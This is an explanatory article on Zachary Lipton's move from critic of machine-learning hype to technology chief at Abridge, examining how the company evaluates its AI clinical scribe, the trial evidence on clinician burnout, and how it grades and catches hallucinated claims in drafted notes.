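# Zachary Lipton at Abridge: evaluation, hallucination and trust in AI-written clinical notes

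## From critic of AI hype to Abridge, and what an AI scribe does

Zachary Lipton is an associate professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and chief technology officer of Abridge. The company's main product is an ambient AI scribe, software that records a medical visit and drafts the clinical note from the conversation. Before he joined Abridge, Lipton was known as a critic of his own field. He argued that machine learning researchers often claim more than their experiments support, and that the press and investors reward them for it.

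Abridge now makes claims about how accurate its notes are and why doctors can trust them. Lipton's earlier papers set fairly exact conditions for believing such claims, so readers can check whether he and the company meet those conditions.

Lipton studied mathematics and economics at Columbia University, took a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, San Diego, and worked as a research scientist at Amazon AI during his early years at Carnegie Mellon. He began advising Abridge in 2019, according to *Abridge*, a company profile that Ayyagari and Sundar wrote for investors. On 14 February 2023 the company announced his appointment as chief scientific officer (Abridge, 2023). He also became chief technology officer "a few months later", he said in the Super Data Science Podcast episode *Generative AI for Medicine, with Prof. Zack Lipton* (2024). He has remained a professor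 throughout. He still held both company posts in July 2026, when his Carnegie Mellon staff profile, *Zachary Lipton*, listed him as head of all product development and AI research at Abridge.

Sources disagree on whether Lipton co-founded Abridge. Polevikov and Koshykov (2026), in *Interview with Shiv Rao, CEO of Abridge*, write that Rao, a cardiologist, founded the company with Lipton in 2018. Ayyagari and Sundar instead name Rao, the speech researcher Florian Metze and the product manager Sandeep Konam as the three founders. In the 2023 announcement, Rao welcomed Lipton as a "long-time advisor and academic collaborator". Lipton recalls Rao approaching him around the time of the founding, which may be why he is sometimes called a co-founder. He is probably better described as an early adviser who later became an executive, since the announcement is the company's own record and the closest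 to the events.

Abridge (2026) said in a statement on 11 June that more than 300 health systems use its software, for more than 100 million conversations a year. Polevikov and Koshykov put the company's valuation at $5.3 billion.

### One visit, step by step

The next clinician reads a clinical note to learn what happened, and Rao points out that doctors in the United States get paid for the care they documented. Lipton told Krohn that clinicians spend two hours on clerical work for every hour of direct care. Abridge's founding idea is that doctor and patient say aloud most of what the note needs. Lipton estimated that a medically knowledgeable assistant taking notes in the room could produce a first draft that was "maybe 90, 95% of the way there".

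Suppose a patient with diabetes comes in to talk about Ozempic. Her doctor opens the Abridge app on a work phone. The app gets the day's schedule from the hospital's electronic health record (EHR), so the doctor taps the right appointment and starts recording. The doctor doesn't need a special microphone.

Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. Drug names are a particular problem because new ones appear all the time, and a model assigns almost no probability to a word it wasn't trained on. Abridge used to buy its speech recognition from other companies, and Lipton said the systems then on the market got something like 4% of newly introduced medical terms right. One transcribed COVID-19 as "COBRA-19", and Ozempic could come out as "Olympic". Abridge now runs its own speech models, and its staff collect new drug and disease names and put them in context for training. Another model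 identifies exactly when each word occurs in the recording.

The software also has to work out who is speaking, a step called diarisation. A remark such as "I had that last year" belongs in the patient's history only if the patient said it, and a parent or an interpreter may also be in the room.

Next the software sorts the content into the note's sections, such as the history of the present illness, the medication list, and the assessment and plan. Language models then write the draft note. Rao told Polevikov and Koshykov that Abridge's own models drive 70 to 80% of what the company does, and that about 30% involves a leading general-purpose model from another developer. The models mostly compose new sentences instead of copying old ones, so a patient's "heart attack" may become "myocardial infarction". This rewriting is useful, but it can also introduce claims that neither the transcript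 nor the record supports. Automatic checks look for such claims before the draft reaches the doctor.

The draft note then goes into the EHR. The doctor reads it, corrects it and adds whatever she thought but didn't say aloud. If she doubts a phrase, a feature called Linked Evidence takes her to the part of the conversation it's based on. She then signs the note.

These components depend on one another. A better speech model changes the text that the drafting model receives, which may make the drafts better or worse. Lipton said the lazy approach is to finish one component, freeze it and move on to the next, until engineers can only patch the output at the end, which he called "bandaid world". Abridge tries to improve the components in parallel, so it also has to test the whole chain before each significant release.

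The product has grown since Lipton described it in 2024. In the June 2026 statement, Abridge also described preparing notes before the visit, suggesting topics for the doctor to raise during it, and drafting billing codes and orders afterwards. Suggesting topics is a bigger step than drafting because the software influences the conversation it records.

### The standards he set for others

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) examined the word "interpretable", which researchers used often but seldom defined. Many called their models interpretable and said that this would make people trust them. Lipton sorted what they might mean into two groups. Transparency concerns how a model works, such as whether a person could step through the whole calculation or make sense of each part of it. Post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced after the fact, which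 doesn't necessarily show how the model arrived at it.

He was just as strict about "trust". If trust only means confidence that a model is accurate, he argued, then an accurate model is already trustworthy and an explanation adds nothing. But trust can also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases a model gets wrong, as well as how many. Handing over control doesn't make results worse on average if the model fails where people also fail, but if it fails on cases that people get right, there may always be a reason to keep a person watching. A scribe that occasionally writes down something nobody said seems to make the second kind of error, because a doctor who was in the room would rarely make the same mistake.

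It follows from the essay that anyone who calls a model interpretable should define the term, and anyone who offers post-hoc explanations should state their purpose and show evidence that they achieve it. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users could end up, "deliberately or not", with plausible and misleading ones. But he did not think transparency should always take priority. He wrote that building doctors' trust with transparent models might conflict with the longer-term goal of improving health care.

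Two years later he widened the attack. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, named four faults that they thought were spreading:

- Researchers present speculation as explanation. The inventors of batch normalization, a popular training technique, credited its success to reducing "internal covariate shift" and never specified how to measure that shift. Others went on to repeat the idea as fact.
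- They fail to identify where their gains come from. One team of researchers re-examined a series of advances that had gone down to the credit of new network designs, and found that better tuning of the training settings explained them. With equal tuning, a design hardly changed since 1997 came out on top.
- They use mathematics to impress, a fault that the pair call "mathiness". Early in his doctorate, Lipton recalled, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations, because reviewers found them convincing.
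- They misuse language. Lipton and Steinhardt objected to a claim of "dermatologist-level" skin cancer classification on the ground that dermatologists have to cope with unpredictable changes, while the classifier had a low error rate only on test images drawn from the same source as its training images.

Lipton and Steinhardt proposed ordinary remedies: analysing errors, checking that results hold under different settings or on other datasets, and running ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component at a time and measure again. They counted themselves among the offenders (Lipton had misused the term "generative model" in an earlier paper). They also accepted that strict standards can delay useful work. The breakthrough paper on image recognition combined several techniques without ablations, and some of those techniques turned out to be unnecessary, but they thought the extra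 experiments might not have justified the wait. These are therefore strong rules of thumb, and a company that breaks one has not necessarily done something disgraceful, but it should tell its readers why.

Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that incentives were part of the problem. Lipton drew on his own dealings with investors, who were sometimes attracted to startups because the press had covered their research. When media attention helps a company raise money, the company has a reason to describe its results in whatever way will get covered. Lipton now runs research at a heavily funded startup, where the same incentive could apply.

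He had been complaining about that coverage for some time. As a doctoral student, he wrote in *The AI Misinformation Epidemic*, a post on his blog Approximately Correct, that articles on deep learning drew roughly ten times as many readers as other data science stories, and that this attracted opportunists. He worried that voters and politicians who could not follow the subject would be unable to regulate it. In a 2018 interview with the *Guardian*, excerpted in Memex's *The unhinged discourse around AI*, he said one piece of "interesting-ish research" had turned into "sensationalized crap". That September he told a conference audience that it was getting harder to tell real advances from "snake oil", according to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped* (2018). He blamed the media for failing to separate the two, and said policymakers don't read the scientific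 literature but do read clickbait.

### Testing medical models from inside the industry

Lipton kept criticizing AI hype after he joined Abridge. By 2024 many groups were releasing "medical" language models, which they made by training a general-purpose model further on medical text, often research articles from the PubMed database. They typically reported that the extra training helped. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it did. Lipton and one of his three co-authors, Michael Oberst, listed Abridge as an affiliation, and the paper's acknowledgments list the company among the funders.

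They compared each medical model with the exact model it came from, so that medical training was the only difference. They tested seven medical language models and two that also handle images, using multiple-choice and other closed-ended medical questions from 13 text datasets and 8 image datasets. Two precautions set the work apart. Models are very sensitive to how a question is laid out, so the team searched up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples for each model separately and kept whichever did best on a validation set. To account for chance, they redrew the test questions at random 10,000 times, recalculated the difference in accuracy each time, and counted a win or a loss only if the 95% confidence interval for that difference excluded zero.

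With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models beat their base models in 12.1% of cases, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Only one of the seven, BioMistral-7B, won more often than it lost whether or not the prompt included worked examples, and its absolute performance was fairly weak.

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison without the precautions, tuning the prompt for the medical model alone and counting any difference in raw accuracy as a win. With no worked examples in the prompt, the medical language models' win rate rose from 9.4% to 70.5%. The models and test questions were the same in both cases, so the apparent benefit came almost entirely from how they were compared, which is an example of the second fault described in "Troubling Trends".

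An extended version followed. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, raised the count to ten medical language models and added questions about real clinical notes, which are closer to Abridge's business. They also went through the original reports on the models they tested and found none that had checked its improvements for statistical significance. Their results for the language models, with every prompt tuned fairly, were these:

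| Questions | Worked examples in prompt | Medical model wins | Tie | Medical model loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | None | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes | None | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

(The medical knowledge figures differ slightly from the earlier ones because the first paper averaged across models, while the second pooled all the comparisons.)

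The bottom row looks the worst for medical training, but it is based on only three datasets and 30 comparisons, so I would not rely on it heavily.

The clinical-note results also have exceptions. Without worked examples, Clinical-Camel-70B won on 87.5% of the datasets and Med42-v1-70B on 75%, and neither lost on any. Both had trained on conversational material as well as medical text, and both started from a base model with no training in following instructions. Their gains may therefore have come more from learning to answer questions than from learning medicine. Further training on each specific task gave the medical models a small edge on medical knowledge (1.6% in accuracy on average) and none on clinical notes.

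Neither study involved a model drafting a note, so the results bear only indirectly on AI scribes. The models are also old, but the method is less dated, and Abridge's plans offer a chance to use it. In June 2026 the company announced that it was working with the chipmaker NVIDIA on a model for clinical conversations, starting from NVIDIA's open Nemotron models and adding clinical training early. Abridge expects this to improve "accuracy, precision, and reliability".

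That expectation may well be right. Much of the medical training that Jeong and colleagues tested used public articles, which may already have been in the general models' training data, whereas Abridge plans to use de-identified data and to intervene at every stage of training. But Lipton and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that any claim of improvement from medical training needs a rigorous head-to-head comparison with the base model. The June announcement predicted an improvement without such a comparison. Abridge can run one once the model exists, because Nemotron's weights are public.

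### Why he wanted the company job

Lipton traces his interest in the field to his time as a patient with a condition that doctors were not sure how to treat. He told Krohn that he went into machine learning because he thought it would let him help medicine advance without having gone to medical school.

Lipton explains how his research and the company fit together by starting with the name of his university group, the Approximately Correct Machine Intelligence Lab. The name is partly a pun on a term from learning theory, but he also means that a machine learning problem, as academics write it down, only approximates what anyone needs. The real goal might be to end physician burnout. A researcher narrows this to helping people write accurate notes faster, and then to a task that fits in a paper: given a set of transcripts and notes, build a model that gets a high ROUGE score on a test set.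 (ROUGE measures how much the model's wording overlaps with a reference text.) A doctor might care a little about that score, but it leaves out a great deal, including the new drugs, users and habits that appear after the test set is finished.

He gave this account to a friendly host about a week after Abridge announced a $150 million funding round, and it flatters the move. But Lipton had expressed the idea behind it seven years before he took the job, when he wrote in "Mythos" that machine learning problems are often "imperfect matches for the real-life tasks they are meant to solve".

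As an academic, Lipton had tried to make theory account for more of the real problem, for instance by studying what happens when the data change after training. He said that machine learning scientists at most large companies never get near that problem. They build a model and hand it off, and a product manager gets the call when it fails a customer. He wanted to take responsibility for the problem himself, which to him meant working with the product managers, shadowing doctors in the hospital and reading all their feedback.

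## How Lipton says AI-written notes should be evaluated

A clinical note has no single correct version, unlike a speech recogniser's transcript, which can be checked against the doctor's words. Suppose the doctor tells her patient to stay on the same dose and have another blood test in three months. One good note might read "continue semaglutide 0.5 mg weekly, recheck A1c in 12 weeks", and another "no change to Ozempic, repeat HbA1c in three months". They share hardly any words, so a measure of overlap such as ROUGE would give one a low score if the other were the reference. A third note that copied the first but put 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg would score very well against it, even though the error could hurt the patient.

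In *Pioneering the Science of AI Evaluation*, a white paper that Abridge first published in 2024, Oberst, Liang and Lipton say that any automatic metric captures only part of what makes a note good, because free text is hard to grade and notes have several uses. They call human judgment "the gold standard" but still compute many metrics, mainly to guide early development before clinicians compare the results.

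### Scoring the transcript

The white paper gives a speech recognition example in which a patient talks about back pain and Advil. The correct transcript has 24 words. The machine's version leaves out three of them and replaces "taking" with "taken", and these four errors give a word error rate of 4/24, or 0.167. Four of the 24 words count as medical terms ("feeling", "pain", "back" and "Advil"), and three of them appear in the machine's version, so its medical term recall is 75%.

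Word error rate counts a lost "Advil" and a lost "the" equally, which is why Abridge also measures term recall. But term recall gives "feeling" the same weight as "Advil", and it doesn't penalise a system for adding a drug name. A system that drops the "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the meaning, but it makes only one word error and probably loses no medical terms.

On one of its internal sets of medical conversations, Abridge got these results:

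| Speech model | Word error rate | Medical term recall |
|---|---|---|
| Abridge | 12.7% | 97.0% |
| Google Medical Conversations | 16.6% | 96.4% |
| AWS Transcribe | 17.1% | 92.9% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-2 | 17.9% | 94.6% |

(The figures seem to come from a later update of the white paper, since Abridge's *Becoming the Benchmark for Healthcare AI* announced the gain over the next-best system a year after the first edition.)

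Abridge's word error rate is 24% lower than Google's in relative terms, but its lead on medical terms is only 0.6 percentage points. The test set is private, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison. Abridge has a good reason not to release patient recordings, but it could still report the test set's size and confidence intervals for the differences, and the white paper gives neither. Without the intervals, readers can't hold these results to the standard Lipton applied to other groups' medical models.

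Abridge also reports 83% fewer errors than Google's model and 81% fewer than OpenAI's Whisper v3 on newly released drug names. Its own team designed the test set to be full of such names, and the company collects new names for training, so a large lead isn't surprising. The difference may still matter a lot to a doctor who prescribes those drugs.

The white paper is less precise about other languages. Abridge translated English transcripts into languages such as Spanish and had its software write notes from the translations. Recall of medical terms in those notes was more than 80% of the recall from the English originals, which Oberst and colleagues describe as "comparable performance". A figure just above 80% would mean losing almost a fifth of the terms that the English version captured. Lipton and Steinhardt criticised this kind of imprecise wording in 2018, and the exact figure would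 have shown how close the results were.

### From a better score to a release

A new model that scores well still has to pass several stages of review. Abridge's clinicians first spot-check its notes on a chosen set of visits, partly to judge qualities that are hard to measure, such as style. Licensed clinicians then do a blinded head-to-head review. They compare two notes for the same visit side by side, one from the current system and one from the candidate, without knowing which is which, so they can't favour a note because it came from the new system.

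If the candidate wins, a small group of specially trained clinicians uses it with real patients. They stay in frequent contact with Abridge, which instructs them to edit vigilantly and give detailed feedback. The company widens the release only once it's satisfied that these users are better off.

After release, Abridge tracks how much clinicians edit the drafts and how they rate them out of five stars. Over one three-month period, drafts from English-language visits averaged 4.3 stars. Ratings for Spanish-language visits rose from 3.7 in February to 4.1 in the latest month reported. This data is easy to collect, and there is enough of it to compare groups of patients, but it's ambiguous. Few edits might mean that the draft was good or that the doctor was in a hurry.

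Abridge's developers use written comments differently, to find faults that nobody had thought to test for. A note might confuse a parent who speaks during the visit with the infant who is the patient, or it might record a patient's mistaken account of her diagnosis instead of the doctor's correction. The developers turn such complaints into new tests.

The process seems sensible, and it follows Lipton's view that a fixed dataset can't stand in for the real task. But head-to-head review compares Abridge only with its own previous version. A series of wins would show that reviewers keep preferring the newer notes without showing how many errors remain, and a reviewer may prefer a fluent note that contains a mistake. Abridge published separate figures on error detection in 2025. The white paper describes the head-to-head reviews but gives no results from them.

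### Why Abridge can check the votes early

Clinicians' time is expensive, so Abridge wants to stop a head-to-head review as soon as the winner is clear. An ordinary statistical test is unreliable for this because a 5% false positive rate holds only if the team checks the result once, after a number of votes fixed in advance. If the team checks after every vote and stops at the first significant result, it is more likely to mistake a lucky streak for a real difference. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the false positive rate to about 19%, and with no limit on the number of votes, it approaches 100%.

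Oberst and colleagues therefore use an anytime-valid test, which keeps its guarantee however long the trial runs and however often anyone checks the results. Abridge doesn't publish its exact test, but a simple bet illustrates the principle. The evaluator starts with a total of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 each time a reviewer prefers the new system, and multiplies it by 0.5 each time the reviewer prefers the old one. If the total ever reaches 20, the evaluator declares the new system better.

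If the two systems are equally good, each vote is a coin toss, and the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. The bet is fair, so its expected value never rises above the starting stake. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 in 20, or 5%.

With 16 wins in 20 votes, the total is 1.5¹⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 41, and the new system wins. With 14 wins, the total is only about 4.6, so the trial continues. Fifteen wins would be enough in an ordinary one-sided test planned for exactly 20 votes, but here they bring the total to only 13.7, which isn't enough. This stricter requirement is the tradeoff for being allowed to check the results early, which lets a much better system win quickly. Eight straight wins, for example, bring the total to 25.6, which is enough to win.

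On this point Abridge's stated practice is clearly stricter than that of the medical-model developers Lipton criticised, who had reported no significance tests.

### Language models as graders

By November 2026, Abridge routinely used LLM judges, language models that grade the output of other models, in its evaluations. The white paper hadn't mentioned them. Abridge says on its technical blog that the judges give developers quick feedback before release and then assess thousands of live notes every day. The company first checks the judges against clinicians' annotations, so human judgment remains the standard, but clinicians no longer have to read every graded note.

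How far to trust an LLM judge depends on how often it agrees with clinicians, especially on serious errors. The judge may also miss the same kinds of errors as the model that wrote the note. Abridge's introductory post gives no agreement figure. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* found strong agreement between LLM judges and human raters, which is encouraging, but they were grading summaries of patient records rather than notes drafted from conversations.

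Abridge researchers have also tried to work out what a judge should look for. In *From Feedback to Checklists*, Zhou, Giorgi and colleagues (2025) used comments and star ratings from more than 21,000 visits. Lipton is not an author, and Zhou did the work as an intern at Abridge. The researchers gave the comments to a language model in batches and asked it to propose yes-or-no checks that a good note should pass, such as whether the plan gives a timeline for follow-up.

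They then merged duplicates and dropped questions that didn't apply to every visit. They tested whether a judge could apply each remaining question by taking ten notes that passed it and having a model rewrite each one so that it should fail. If the judge missed too many of the failures, they discarded the question. This left 25 questions for the assessment and plan, the section with the diagnosis and next steps. For comparison, they had a model write ten questions without seeing any feedback.

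The feedback-based checklist, the longer of the two, predicted star ratings with an accuracy of 0.70, against 0.62 for the shorter one. In 109 pairs of notes, it also gave significantly higher scores to the notes that Abridge's clinical experts preferred, while the shorter checklist didn't. When the researchers damaged good notes by repeating sentences or shuffling their order, only the feedback-based checklist's scores changed reliably.

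These results are less impressive than they first look. The model predicted the ratings from the questions that each doctor's written comment touched on, not from the note's own scores, so the 0.70 doesn't measure how well the checklist would predict a rating for a note that nobody had commented on. The comparison also sets 25 questions against 10, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the feedback rather than the longer list. This is the second fault that "Troubling Trends" describes, and testing 25 questions written without feedback would have been an easy check. Zhou and colleagues do acknowledge that they relied heavily on unverified language model outputs.

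### Does it help the doctor?

Lipton described the real goal as ending physician burnout, with note quality only a means to that. The best evidence on this comes from a randomized trial of Abridge at UW Health, a Wisconsin health system. Afshar and Baumann (2026) disclose in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* that UW Health bought the licences and that Abridge provided no funding.

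The trial ran for 24 weeks with 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, the researchers randomly assigned them to three waves, which got the software in week 1, week 7 or week 13. Clinicians still waiting for it served as the comparison group.

*Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Xi, 2026) reports two main outcomes, both from questionnaires scored from 1 to 5. The burnout score, which combines exhaustion and disengagement from other people, fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04). The researchers called this rise non-significant because they had split the usual 5% threshold between the two outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025.

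Clinicians also spent about 21 fewer minutes on notes per eight-hour day. This saving remained when Afshar and Baumann removed the most extreme observations, some of which were artefacts of how they had standardised the working day. Rethinking Clinical Trials gives an average saving of 30 minutes in after-hours work, but without the top 3% of observations this shrinks to about 11 minutes and the confidence interval reaches zero. The 21-minute figure is therefore safer to quote.

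The trial is good evidence that Abridge reduced burnout at UW Health, though perhaps by less than the scores suggest. The participants were willing to try the software and knew when they had it, which could have affected their questionnaire answers. About 98% of visits involved patients who preferred English, so the trial provides little evidence of how Abridge performs in other languages.

Afshar and Baumann also point out that they had no control over software updates and no notice of them, so the scribe may have changed between week 2 and week 15. In 2026 Abridge described shipping model updates "quietly", which it presents as a convenience because health systems have nothing to install, but this is a problem for anyone trying to evaluate the product independently. UW Health dealt with this by checking its usage data for sudden shifts over rolling two-week periods. Abridge could make independent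 evaluation easier by publishing a dated log of its updates.

Results from studies without randomization are more mixed. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout (2025)* followed 263 clinicians in six health systems and found that the share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with Abridge. It compared the same clinicians before and after, with no control group, and at least one author was affiliated with Abridge. A much larger study covered 8,581 clinicians at five health systems that used Abridge or one of two competitors. Those who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours, according to Pennic (2026), in *AI Scribes Deliver Modest EHR Time Savings Across 5 Major Health Systems*. The study's senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, thought such modest savings were unlikely to fully explain the changes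 in burnout (quoted in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time*). Perhaps doctors benefit more from not having to type while they listen than from the time saved.

### Who else has graded the notes

None of this is much evidence of whether the notes are good, and most of the public figures on note quality come from Abridge. The UW Health team did grade 7,966 notes, apparently with an LLM judge, and the notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. But Afshar and Baumann report no comparable score for clinicians' own notes, so it's hard to know whether 4.44 is good.

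In partial reply, Abridge says it gives technical support to outside teams running randomized trials, and the white paper ends with a hope for "a common industry framework for apples-to-apples comparisons". Not all existing comparisons favour Abridge.

*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) reviews two of them. In one, 18 emergency physicians used both Abridge and Microsoft's competing tool, DAX Copilot. DAX scored higher on note quality, with a median of 39 against 36.5, but the physicians had no overall preference after the researchers adjusted for which tool they used first. The other study compared Abridge with human scribes over 710 emergency visits. Abridge's notes were similar in quality to the scribes' for adults but worse for children. For adult patients, physicians spent 4.3 minutes in the notes section with Abridge and 1.8 with a scribe. Emergency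 departments are noisy and full of interruptions, so these results may not carry over to an ordinary clinic.

*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), a newer randomized trial, had 160 outpatient clinicians try two products in turn, and one did notably better on satisfaction and time spent on notes, according to HIStalk. Abridge was probably one of the two, because the researchers are from Duke, and *Duke Health, Abridge partner for clinical ambient AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a pilot of Abridge there with 160 clinicians, after which Duke chose the company. Duke's choice doesn't establish which product did better in the trial, since health systems also buy software for reasons such as price and security.

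Abridge has published a comparison of its product with those of two unnamed vendors at Northwestern Medicine. Visit volume rose by 15.1% with Abridge, compared with 5.9% and 2.9% with the others, and the units used for billing rose by 6.3%, compared with 4.2% and 5.3%. These are business results, which a scribe could improve without writing a more accurate note.

Comparing the scribes' accuracy would require each one to process the same visits and clinicians to grade the notes without knowing which product wrote them. The closest attempt that Wolfe and Welsh describe is a Veterans Health Administration study in which two scribes documented standardized visits with simulated patients. Specialists gave the notes an average of 36.2 out of 50 and raised concerns about invented content, but the review identifies the products only as A and B.

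Simulated visits also avoid the privacy problem that keeps Abridge from releasing its own test sets, and public material for a similar test already exists. The good notes that Zhou and colleagues damaged came from ACI-bench, an open collection of 207 visit transcripts with reference notes. Abridge could run its current system on those transcripts, publish the drafts and let anyone grade them.

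## What counts as a hallucination in a clinical note, and how many are caught

Anyone counting hallucinations in a clinical note must first decide how to treat a statement that is probably true but that nobody made. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, a white paper from August 2025, proposes an answer. Abridge lists Davis Liang, Michael Oberst, Chenhao Tan and Lipton as its authors, so Lipton is more directly responsible for its claims than for the company's advertising.

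The four prefer "unsupported claim" to "hallucination", which they think lumps together very different errors. They grade each claim in a draft note on how well the transcript supports it and on how much harm it could do.

### Support and severity

| Level of support | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | The transcript states the claim explicitly | "Takes Lexapro", when the patient said so |
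| Reasonable inference | Nobody said it, but other readings are highly unlikely and most clinicians would confidently infer it | "Diabetes", from talk of continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c |
| Questionable inference | It's plausible, but so are other readings, and most clinicians wouldn't be confident | "Heart failure", from a mention of digoxin |
| Unmentioned | Nothing in the transcript points to it | A flu shot that nobody discussed |
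| Contradiction | It conflicts with the transcript | "Denies chest pain", when the patient reported it |

(The diabetes and chest pain examples are the white paper's own.)

Liang and colleagues rate the severity of any claim that isn't directly supported. A claim is major if most clinicians would agree that, left uncorrected, it would probably harm the patient's care or has a non-trivial chance of causing substantial harm. It's moderate if some bad effect is plausible but substantial harm is unlikely, and minimal if it would make little or no difference. They also suggest that easily recognised errors may count as less severe, which is hard to reconcile with definitions based on what would happen if nobody corrected the error.

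The chest pain case is easy to grade. It's a contradiction, and it's major because a later doctor might not investigate the patient's heart.

In the diabetes case, the diagnosis is open to doubt because doctors also prescribe metformin and monitor HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, in patients with prediabetes. "Diabetes" could therefore be a questionable inference under the white paper's definition. The patient's record would usually show which condition the patient has, and Abridge's software can draw on it, but the definitions of the five levels refer only to the transcript.

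In a third case, a patient says the antidepressant he has taken for about two years is Prozac, then corrects himself and says it's Lexapro. The first draft says Prozac. A check that only searched the transcript for the drug's name would miss the error because "Prozac" appears there. The white paper doesn't grade the error's severity, but it should count as at least moderate, since the wrong drug in a medication list could lead to a wrong prescription.

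The plan in a note can be wrong in the same way. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) describes a note with a plan to arrange tests that day. The plan was included because testing came up in the conversation, but it wasn't what the doctor and patient finally agreed.

According to the same talk, any check against the transcript can miss errors in the transcript itself. Speech recognition can turn the insulin Humalog into Humulin, a different insulin, or drop the "no" from "no evidence of cancer". A note that repeated either mistake would count as directly supported.

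### Where the middle levels come from

The two kinds of inference seem to develop an idea Lipton had published a year earlier. In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) had two language models, GPT-4 and the much smaller Alpaca-13B, summarize everyday conversations, which included both spoken dialogues and written chats that linguists had invented. Two professional fact-checkers marked every passage that conflicted with the conversation or had no support in it. One of the researchers, a linguist, then sorted the errors by type, and the team compared them with errors from older summarization models.

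About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one such passage. Earlier research had found errors in fewer than 5% of the news summaries written by GPT-3, its predecessor, so conversations seem harder to summarize accurately. The team classed about 38% of the language models' errors as "circumstantial inferences", compared with 1% for BART, the most accurate of the older models. In one example, two people discuss who will collect Johnny from kindergarten, and GPT-4 calls him "their son".

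Ferracane and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers leave out what they both already know. For example, parents don't tell each other that Johnny is their son. Similarly, a doctor has little reason to tell a long-standing patient that she has diabetes, but the next clinician to read the note may need to know.

They therefore thought such inferences could be reasonable in casual conversation, but warned that inferring diabetes from a discussion of blood sugar would be more consequential than inferring a family relationship. A year later, the white paper used nearly the same case as its example of a reasonable inference. The mention of metformin makes the inference stronger, but the white paper offers no evidence on how often inferences like this are true in real visits.

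### An earlier attempt to prevent errors

Lipton had encountered the problem before. He co-wrote *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Cluster2Sent, a method meant to limit the drafting model's errors. Abridge helped create the data, which consisted of 6,862 visits with notes by trained annotators. The annotators had linked each sentence of a note to the remarks that supported it.

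Cluster2Sent picks out the remarks relevant to each section of the note and groups those that occur close together. A language model then writes one sentence from each group. To write "amlodipine half a pill a day", the model is given only the few lines in which the doctor lowers the dose, and a doctor who doubts the sentence can check those lines. Abridge's Linked Evidence feature uses a similar idea.

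The researchers compared Cluster2Sent with a model that wrote the whole note from the whole conversation. Cluster2Sent scored about 8 points higher on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. Human raters also read the notes for 45 conversations and judged which sentences were worth keeping (accurate, coherent and not repetitive). The share was 62.0% for the baseline and 74.7% for Cluster2Sent. With the baseline's older type of language model, Cluster2Sent reached 69.0%, so the new method accounted for about 7 points of the gain and a better language model for the rest. "Troubling Trends" had recommended this kind of breakdown.

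However, most of the improvement was in coherence. Incoherent sentences fell from 17% of the total to 5%, while false ones fell only from 10.5% to 9.8%. Raters didn't judge the truth of incoherent or repetitive sentences. Among those they did judge, false ones fell from 14.3% to 11.7%. The phrase "significantly more factual and coherent sentences" in the paper's summary might lead a reader to expect a larger drop in false sentences.

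Narrowing the input also created errors. If the first step sent irrelevant remarks to a section, the model sometimes filled that section with something typical, such as a flu shot. Because the model wrote each sentence separately, one note recorded that the patient both had and denied chest pain, without explaining that one statement was about the present and the other about a past fall. The system also made inferences, such as recording a history of heart disease because the patient took digoxin.

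### The detector and the corrector

Abridge's newer approach also checks the first draft after a model has written it, in two stages.

The detector is a language model that Abridge trained for this task on more than 50,000 examples. Some came from public datasets of hallucinations in general text, and others combined clinical transcripts, patient records and notes. The detector assesses how well each claim in the draft is supported and writes an explanation.

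The corrector receives the claims the detector flagged, with the explanations. It can rewrite a claim to match the conversation and the record, delete it, or dismiss the flag as a false alarm. In the antidepressant case, it replaces Prozac with Lexapro.

Liang and colleagues tested Abridge's system on an internal collection of more than 10,000 realistic encounters. The collection includes claims like those in clinical notes, along with altered versions that are unsupported to varying degrees. Abridge's system caught 97% of the unsupported claims, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, caught 82%.

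Out of 100 unsupported claims, then, Abridge's system missed 3 and GPT-4o missed 18. Since 18/3 = 6, the white paper is right that GPT-4o missed six times as many. (Both percentages are rounded, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 7.4.)

Abridge's advertising makes a different claim. Its *Breakthrough in AI Science* announced that the company's technology was six times more likely to find and fix hallucinations, and its *Hallucinations Webinar* (2025) described the technology as "performing 6x better than standard models". In the published test, Abridge's system caught 97% of errors and GPT-4o caught 82%, so Abridge's was only about 1.2 times as likely to catch an error. For it to be six times as likely, GPT-4o would have had to catch about 16%. The test also covered only one standard model, and there is no separate figure for how often Abridge's corrector properly fixes the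 errors it catches.

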